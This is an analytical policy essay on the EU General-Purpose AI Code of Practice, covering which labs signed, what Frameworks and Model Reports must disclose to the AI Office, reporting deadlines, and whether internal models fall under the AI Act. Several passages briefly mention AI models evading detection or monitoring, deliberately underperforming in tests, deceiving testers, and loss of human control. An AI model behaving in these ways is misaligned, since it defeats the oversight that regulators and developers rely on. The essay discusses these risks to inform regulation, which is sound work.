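# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a Transparency Regime for Frontier AI Labs

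## What is the Code of Practice, and which labs does it bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. If its models are among the most capable, it also commits to sending detailed reports on them to the Commission's AI Office, and most of what it sends stays confidential.

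### The duties in the AI Act

The binding rules are in the Act, not in the Code. They apply to a model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, whether through a programming interface, as a download or inside an app. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions.

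*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, gives every provider of such a model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only this last duty produces something for the general public. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

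The Act's upper tier covers models that pose systemic risks, which are risks specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely and seriously damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four additional duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find its weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

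Under *Article 51*, also in the European Commission's text, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong in the upper tier, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model at all. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above this threshold, though the labs have since superseded all four.

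A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a challenge does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

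Training computation is a useful trigger because a lab can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a proxy for capability. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example if better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations. If a lab reached frontier capability with less computation than that, its model would be classified as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission learned of it some other way and designated it.

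The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and provides that every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. A lab that reports to the AI Office is therefore reporting to the EU's executive, which also proposes the EU's laws and negotiates its trade agreements.

### How the Code came about

The Act requires a provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify what would count as doing so. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill that gap, and the Commission began work on one in July 2024. A first consultation received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, civil society and universities attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).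 Four working groups then discussed successive drafts under independent chairs and vice-chairs.

Three drafts preceded the final text, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission later reported over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The final version came ten weeks late, which left companies a little over three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

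On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, declared the Code an adequate way to show compliance. Digital Policy Alert counts twelve commitments in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one each and apply to providers of all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter contains the other ten and applies only to the upper tier.

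The Transparency chapter is less likely to reveal dangerous capabilities than its title suggests. It centres on a standard form, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises as covering such things as a model's licence, architecture, training data and energy use. Signatories must keep the form for ten years, give it to the AI Office on request and, within 14 days, supply the relevant parts to companies building on the model. The chapter encourages publication but does not require it. The Copyright chapter covers topics such as paywalls, web crawlers and complaints from rights holders.

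The Safety and Security chapter covers the risks of a frontier model being misused or escaping human control. Its signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory writes a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits such risks across its models, and a Model Report for each model it releases. Nine of the thirteen experts put their names to this chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

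### What a signature changes

Signing the Code changes little in law. The Commission holds that the Code creates no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in the chapter's opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find a lab in breach of the Act even if it kept every commitment.

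Until a European harmonised standard exists, the Act says providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. Such a standard is a formal technical norm that the Commission requests, and only companies that meet one receive the stronger protection of a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that they comply with the law. Commentators often blur this distinction, as CSET does when it describes the Code as offering a presumption of conformity.

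The practical advantages are larger. The European Commission says that, for companies that adhere to the Code, it will focus enforcement on whether they keep their commitments. It also promised to treat their lapses during the first year as good-faith ones, before its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. When the Commission confirmed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Signatories also sit on a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. It first met at the end of January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

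A signatory may withdraw at any time. This would be a serious weakness in a purely voluntary pledge, but a company that leaves the Code still has all the same duties and loses the easier way to show that it meets them. The think tank interface (2025) contrasted the Code with the G7's Hiroshima process and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading labs made in 2024, and argued that the Code matters because enforceable legislation backs it.

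### Who has signed and who has not

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first signatories in August 2025. A few small firms have since dropped off the list. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, version of 9 September 2026) lists 21 full signatories and one partial signatory.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI; also AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | By adhering to the Code |
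| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | By the Code for systemic risk; by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Not on the list | Meta; all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | By other means throughout |

The most important signatories are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with xAI, which accepted the Safety and Security chapter on systemic risk but declined the other two chapters. Most of the smaller signatories do not build models near the frontier, so the Safety and Security chapter has little or no practical effect on them.

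A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for non-signatories. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Non-signatories do not have to follow the Code's fixed calendar and format, which is a real loss to the AI Office if it wants comparable documents from every lab at comparable times.

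Meta's refusal to sign matters most. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). The Commission flatly denies this. Kaplan had a point about detail, since the Act contains nothing like the chapter's procedures, and CSET judged them far more demanding than the industry's practice at the time. But a code of practice is meant to supply detail, and a company that dislikes the Code's way of managing systemic risk can propose another. Meta does not object to such codes on principle, since in 2026 it signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as the European Commission announced.

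Meta's refusal has mattered more since its models caught up. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder and said that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. A model that equals the most advanced ones has "high impact capabilities" almost by definition, so on Meta's own account Muse Wonder belongs in the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, argued that Meta's duties in Europe now depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model independently. That cannot be right for the duties at issue here, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as she had explained a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*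 (2026).

Those duties begin when the model reaches the EU market. Meta planned to run the paid tier of its Muse agent on Muse Wonder, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the agent's upcoming EU launch, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*. If the launch includes the paid tier, the AI Office will have to supervise a frontier model from a company that has not promised to give it a Model Report.

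The companies that signed gave mostly practical reasons. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and to grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Enthusiasm was less common. TechInformed described the big companies as having "bitten the bullet", and Mistral had joined other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, a request the Commission refused. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

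### Telling the regulator and telling the public

Companies disclose much less to the public than to the Commission. Under Article 78 of the Act, the AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential, including trade secrets. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They publish none for models that are no riskier than others already on the market. CSET, which otherwise viewed the chapter favourably, regretted this as a significant limit on outside scrutiny.

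What a lab tells the AI Office and what it tells the public can differ greatly on the questions that people worried about rapid progress most want answered. A Framework, for example, must contain the lab's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office gets that estimate unredacted within five business days of the lab confirming the document. A researcher, journalist or member of parliament may see only what the lab chooses to post on its website.

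## What must a lab tell the AI Office about a model?

In its Framework, a signatory tells the AI Office in advance how it will judge risk. In each Model Report, it applies those rules to one model, presents its test results and argues that the risks are acceptable. The required contents are extensive, partly because the drafters had only a few large companies in mind. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written for about 5 to 15 providers and expected the AI Office to receive "unique information" as a result.

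### Which risks a lab must cover

Both documents address a model's risks one by one, so the choice of risks determines much of what the AI Office learns. Every signatory must analyse the four specified risks, which Samwald and colleagues define in an appendix. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk means that a model enables attacks or accidents of these kinds, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain the weapons. Cyber offence means enabling sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

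A lab must also look for other systemic risks. The appendix lists examples to consider, from major accidents to concentration of power, but the lab decides which of them its model poses.

The Code lists automated AI research, in which models do the work of the people who build them, as a risk source and not as one of the four specified risks. Risk sources are features of a model that might give rise to a risk. They include fourteen capabilities, among them the ability to automate AI research and development and the ability to self-improve. Automated AI research also appears in the definition of loss of control, which may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

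This placement matters because labs must set danger levels and estimate dates for risks, but not for sources of risk. A lab needs danger levels for loss of control, but it could base them entirely on a model's ability to escape monitoring. If its models then doubled the speed of its research while remaining obedient, the lab could truthfully report that its loss-of-control level had not changed.

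### The Framework

For each specified risk, the lab defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of model capability at which the danger increases. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The lab describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also explains why its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail.

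The Framework also explains when during development the lab will run quick, lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It states who inside the company oversees, manages, monitors and provides assurance on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for this division of roles.

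OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its full Framework, provides an example of the tiers a lab uses in practice. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The document sets out three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the third if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier covers models that enable a novice to create a known threat, and the third includes models that enable an expert to develop a new one.

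These descriptions are fairly concrete, though OpenAI keeps some discretion. It sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a tier, but the final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

The tiers for loss of control are weaker. OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, yet none of the three measures self-improvement separately. The second tier requires a model both to roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks and to reliably evade detection, while the first covers models that fall short of expert skill. A model that could do an expert's research but could not hide its behaviour would fit neither tier, though it is one of the most important cases for anyone watching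 for a rapid gain in capability.

For harmful manipulation, the summary contains no tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing before release. That may well be right, because a model's effect on an election is hard to measure before release. However, the Code lets a lab replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it specifies, and harmful manipulation is one of those four. Either the confidential version of OpenAI's Framework has tiers that the summary omits, or OpenAI is not meeting Measure 4.1.

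Labs must define their risk tiers in advance, but Measure 1.3 lets them revise their Frameworks as appropriate, so a lab could move a tier that had become inconvenient. It would have to record how and why in a changelog, which would at least make the change visible to the AI Office. Defining tiers in advance is therefore a weaker protection than CSET suggested when it argued that labs cannot relax their risk tolerance just before a release.

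For early warning, the most valuable part of the Framework is the lab's estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its current models have reached. The lab makes this estimate for each risk that has tiers. The estimate concerns having such a model, not releasing it. It may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The lab must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

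METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how a lab could do this well. For each risk, the lab fills in the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing its current highest tier, and gives its reasons. The template also has a separate tier for AI research. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds in half of its attempts at realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of the lab's researchers. A lab would set higher thresholds today, but it could use the same format.

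The Code does not require this much precision. A lab could plausibly comply by estimating that it will pass its highest tier in "one to five years" and giving a paragraph of reasons. The Code's recitals also state that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This protects a lab whose honest forecast turns out to be wrong, which should encourage candour, but it also makes a careless forecast harder to criticise.

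### The Model Report

The required level of detail varies greatly across the Model Report, as the wording of Measures 7.1 to 7.5 shows.

| Measure | What the lab supplies | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training and capabilities, and how it differs from the lab's other released models | "High-level description" |
| 7.1 | How people have used the model and will use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models | "Description" |
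| 7.1 | The model specification | Principles, priorities, refused topics and system prompt |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, and when that would stop being true | "Detailed justification" of acceptability; foreseeable conditions for failure |
| 7.3 | Evaluation results and methods | "All results" relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples per evaluation |
| 7.3 | Safeguards, their limitations and security measures | All that the lab has put in place |
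| 7.3 | Plans for the next six months and expected differences in future models | "High-level description" |
| 7.4 | Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Any available, within confidentiality limits |
| 7.5 | Material changes to the risk landscape | Information "relevant for the AI Office to understand" them |

The Code's requirements are strictest for work the lab has already done and loosest for future work. The lab must send the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

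The model specification describes how the lab wants the model to behave. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. AI Office staff can compare the specification with how the model behaved in tests.

The case for acceptable risk in Measure 7.2 is the core of the report. The lab must explain how it reached its decision, how large a safety margin it used and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument. Suppose a lab argues that its model cannot sabotage anything important because a monitor reads the model's reasoning. That argument would fail if the reasoning no longer revealed what the model was doing, and the lab would then have grounds to update the report. The AI Office can therefore also use a well-chosen list of conditions to know what to watch for.

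Measure 7.3 then requires the lab to give its evidence, describing the tasks, the scoring and any human baseline for each relevant evaluation. The lab must also explain how it tried to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the Code requires labs to at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The lab must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when fully elicited.

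The random samples help AI Office staff interpret a score. A transcript may show that a model failed a hacking task because a tool crashed rather than because it lacked the skill. But five samples reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model tries to deceive its testers in 1% of runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including such a run, and it would take about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the lab to include any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and to send more random samples if the AI Office requests them. However, the lab decides which transcripts meet that description, so AI Office staff would need some reason to suspect a problem before they knew to ask for more.

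Comparing one lab's results with another's is more difficult. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that labs use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. They also mainly test the standard public version of a model and give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, where selected users may receive a version that poses different risks. AI Office staff might therefore be able to track one lab's progress across its reports but not tell which lab's model is more dangerous.

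### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the lab's own tests, with two exceptions. The lab may go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, under a rule explained below. It may also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

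Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. To count as independent, they must, among other things, not depend on the lab financially. The lab must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, a substantial period for companies that release models every few months.

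The Model Report includes the evaluators' reports, if they are available and confidentiality agreements allow it, and explains why the lab chose those evaluators. It also describes the access they had, unless the lab arranges for the evaluators to describe it directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting is the better option, because a lab has little reason to stress that it gave its testers too little time.

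### When a lab may report less

The "similarly safe or safer" rule spares labs from repeating work on models that add no material risk. The lab compares the new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no other known difference from the reference that could materially increase the risk. The lab may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

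A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could therefore serve as references even though no one had assessed them under the Code. Both are now far behind the frontier, so the exemption mainly helps cheaper and smaller models.

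A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, which must justify the model's status. But the lab no longer needs outside evaluators, before or after release, for any risk for which the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, the lab also does not have to update the report regularly or publish a summary. METR reads the rule as also allowing lighter evaluations and simpler reporting.

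For early warning, this is mostly a sensible way to reduce work, because a model that represents a large advance should fail the benchmark comparison. But a much stronger model cannot score noticeably higher on a benchmark where the reference model already scores close to the maximum. The requirement that benchmarks be "at least state-of-the-art" should exclude such benchmarks if the lab applies it strictly. Small gains could also accumulate, because the Code does not expressly prevent a model that qualified under the rule from becoming the next reference model once it has completed the full assessment.

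Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may include less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These allowances matter little at present because none of the leading labs is small. They could matter more if better algorithms let a small company build a frontier model cheaply, because its report might then be the least detailed.

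### The forward-looking entries

Three entries in the Model Report bear most directly on how fast AI is advancing. Under Measure 7.1, the lab describes how people have used and will use the model, including to develop other models. This is the Code's most direct requirement on automated AI research, but it has no unit of measurement, so a lab whose model writes nearly all its code and a lab whose model occasionally checks for errors could both answer that they use the model "to assist our researchers". METR suggests better measures, such as the share of code and research papers that AI produces, staff surveys about productivity, and experiments on how much AI speeds up the lab's work.

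Measure 7.3 requires the lab to describe the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The lab must also explain how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and list any new safeguards it intends to introduce for them.

Measure 7.5 covers changes to the risk landscape, meaning developments that affect how labs should assess and limit risk. The Code gives four examples:

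- scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, a scaling law being a regular relationship between an input such as computing power and a model's performance;
- new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability;
- information about whether safeguards still work, for instance if humans find a model's written reasoning harder to follow;
- training techniques that make it easier to spread training across many locations.

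These are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and an official could learn a lot from hearing of them early. A much more efficient architecture, for instance, could let labs train dangerous models with less computing than the Act's threshold. But the four items are only examples, and the Measure concerns changes that result from the model in the report. A lab could leave out a breakthrough from a separate project unless it planned to use the breakthrough in the next six months or expected its future models to change as a result.

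An invented case shows how much depends on the way a lab writes these entries. Suppose that a fictional lab, Northlight, releases a model called N4 in January 2027. Its entry on future plans might read:

> We intend to improve N4 through further training and better tools, with help from AI systems where appropriate. We expect future models to reason better and act more autonomously. We will strengthen our safeguards in line with our Framework.

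Almost any lab could have written this in any recent year. A useful entry would be only somewhat longer:

> From February, N4 will design and run most of the training experiments for its successor, N5. Last quarter, AI agents ran 35% of such experiments without human changes, up from 10% the quarter before. We expect 70% by June. We see a 10% chance that N5 will pass our highest AI research tier by March, a 50% chance by July and a 90% chance by December. These dates assume that our computing capacity doubles in May. N5's reasoning may be harder to read than N4's, because we are training it to reason in fewer words. Before N5 runs experiments unsupervised, a separate team will begin reviewing a random tenth of its code changes.

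The second entry gives AI Office staff a rate of change, a set of dates and an assumption they can check in May. They can also see from it that one safeguard may be weakening just as the lab gives its models more responsibility. Northlight would have good commercial reasons to prefer the first entry, which contains nothing a competitor could use and no prediction that could embarrass the company later.

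The first entry might comply, since the Code requires only a high-level description. AI Office staff could argue otherwise, because the recitals state that signatories will interpret every Measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that detail should be proportionate to the risk. Three generic sentences from a frontier lab are hard to defend on either ground. But the AI Office would have to argue this lab by lab, because the Code contains no template or minimum set of figures for these entries.

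### Documents the lab keeps for request

Some information stays with the lab until the AI Office requests it. Under Measure 10.1, the lab must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations and, as far as the lab knows, of how the model fits into larger systems. It must keep these for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing a particular method, but it need not compile them until the AI Office asks.

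Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that the labs partly set themselves. Labs choose what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she says nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She is right about how much the labs decide, but her claim about disclosure goes too far for the Code's signatories. They must justify their risk tiers in the Framework, explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and record key decisions for the AI Office to inspect. The more serious problem is that AI Office staff must know which decisions to ask about.

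Measure 10.1 is also little help with a vague forecast, because it covers the model's design, testing and safeguards but not the lab's plans for the model's successors. If Northlight sent the first of its two entries, the AI Office could ask informally for more detail or use its formal power to request information. It first used that power on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

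## When does the AI Office learn of a model, and what about models kept inside the lab?

The AI Office should learn of a frontier model early, sometimes before the lab begins training it. It learns about the model's capabilities much later, when the lab releases the model. In between, the lab may use the model internally for weeks or months, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that period.

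### From the training plan to the release

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can run from the day a provider learns that its model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so it usually starts long before the model crosses it. *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, notes that training takes considerable planning and that labs allocate the computing power in advance. A lab that approves a run of 4 × 10^25 operations therefore knows that day that it will have to notify the Commission.

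*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In practice, the lab gives an estimate of the computation and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The lab does not have to describe what the model can do, because nobody knows that at this stage.

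A single notification can also cover many later improvements to a model. In guidelines quoted by PPC Land, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anything the same lab does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle. A lab that spent a year improving one base model through further training would not have to notify the AI Office of a new model, even if the result were far more capable, but it would have to update its Model Report.

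A lab that has signed the Code must also confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. It then has five business days to send the Framework to the AI Office.

Northlight, the fictional lab that releases N4 in January 2027, illustrates how the deadlines fit together. Suppose N4 is Northlight's first model under the Code and the lab always waits until the last permitted day.

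| Date | What happens at Northlight | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Managers approve a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| 15 September | Two weeks have passed | Article 52 notification |
| 13 October | Northlight confirms its Framework, four weeks after notifying | Nothing |
| 20 October | Five business days have passed | Framework |
| 2 November | Researchers start using N4 in their daily work | Nothing |
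| 19 January 2027 | Northlight releases N4 in the EU | Model Report, or an interim version |
| 9 February | 15 business days have passed | Full Model Report, if Northlight sent an interim one |
| 19 July | Six months have passed since release | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| 19 January 2028 | Northlight must have reassessed its Framework | Any update to the Framework, within five business days of Northlight confirming it |

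A lab can release a model before anyone at the AI Office has read its Model Report. Northlight, for example, could send several hundred pages and release N4 the same morning.

The lab could even release N4 first and send most of the report later. The Code's Safety and Security chapter lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the lab's case that the risks are acceptable and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not contain the test results. The public could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before AI Office staff receive most of the evidence for the lab's conclusion.

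### Updates after release

A signatory must update a Model Report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. A near miss could provide such grounds, as could giving the model new tools or using it in new ways. The Code sets a firm deadline only for deliberate changes that the lab releases. The lab must finish the new assessment and the update before release. In other cases, the lab has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and then five business days to send it.

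The lab must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable released models. It may skip the update in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the lab will release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the lab has identified.

These exceptions are reasonable for a lab that releases a better model every few months, since each release brings a new report anyway, but they work badly for a lab that stops releasing its best models. Suppose Northlight leaves N4 unchanged through 2027 while N5, which it keeps to itself, takes over most of its research. The AI Office could learn about N5 from the six-monthly update on N4, because every Model Report must describe how the lab's more advanced models may differ from its current ones. But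 since N4 has not changed, the first exception means Northlight does not have to submit that update, however capable N5 has become.

Northlight would still have to reassess its Framework every 12 months, taking into account how it expects to develop and use its models over the next year. The assessment must also list any times the lab broke its own rules. However, Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access only to the Framework and its updates, not to the assessment.

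### Models in use before release

Northlight's eleven weeks of internal use would not be unusual, since labs routinely use their models before releasing them. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites METR's finding that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

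The Code partly covers this period. Signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They must run lighter tests at trigger points, which they might set by the amount of training, the number of people with access or the tools the model can use. Under Measure 4.2, they may keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. So Northlight would need some idea of how dangerous N4 was before its researchers relied on it.

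The Code does not require a lab to share early results with anyone. A full risk assessment and the Model Report that goes with it are normally due only before release. Northlight could keep its results private until January, and if it never released N4, it would never have to submit a Model Report.

The Framework depends less on releases. It must take account of models that the signatory is developing or using, and the signatory must reassess the Framework early if a change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Letting N4 run most of Northlight's experiments might well be such a change. If Northlight then updated its Framework, the AI Office would receive the new version even if N4 were still unreleased. But Northlight's own managers would decide whether the change was serious enough to require a reassessment.

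### Does the Act cover internal models?

The Code cannot add duties to the Act, so the Commission can enforce reporting on internal models only if the Act covers them. The Act's text supports two readings on whether it does.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover models kept inside the lab. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers companies that put AI systems "into service", meaning models together with the software and tools that make them usable, but it does not use that phrase for models themselves. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a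 guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

If that is right, a lab that never meant to release a model might not even have to notify the European Commission about it. In its published answers on the rules, the Commission describes the duty as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market".

The same answers also support a wider reading. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This follows from recital 97 of the Act, which exempts "purely internal processes" only when neither condition holds. A model that sorts a lab's holiday requests is therefore exempt, while one that maintains the servers behind a public chatbot probably is not. Automated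 AI research is harder to classify, because N4's experiments may be essential to products Northlight will sell next year even though they aren't essential to any it sells now.

Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, goes on to state that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Taken literally, this removes the internal-use exemption for those models. But the next sentence excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, so the recital supports arguments both for and against covering models kept inside the lab.

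Pistillo makes a more persuasive argument based on AI systems. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when the company that built it uses it in its own system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". A model that does serious research needs tools, permissions and access to code and computing power, which make it part of a system. On this argument, the Act applies once a lab's European staff start using such a system. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the most capable ones.

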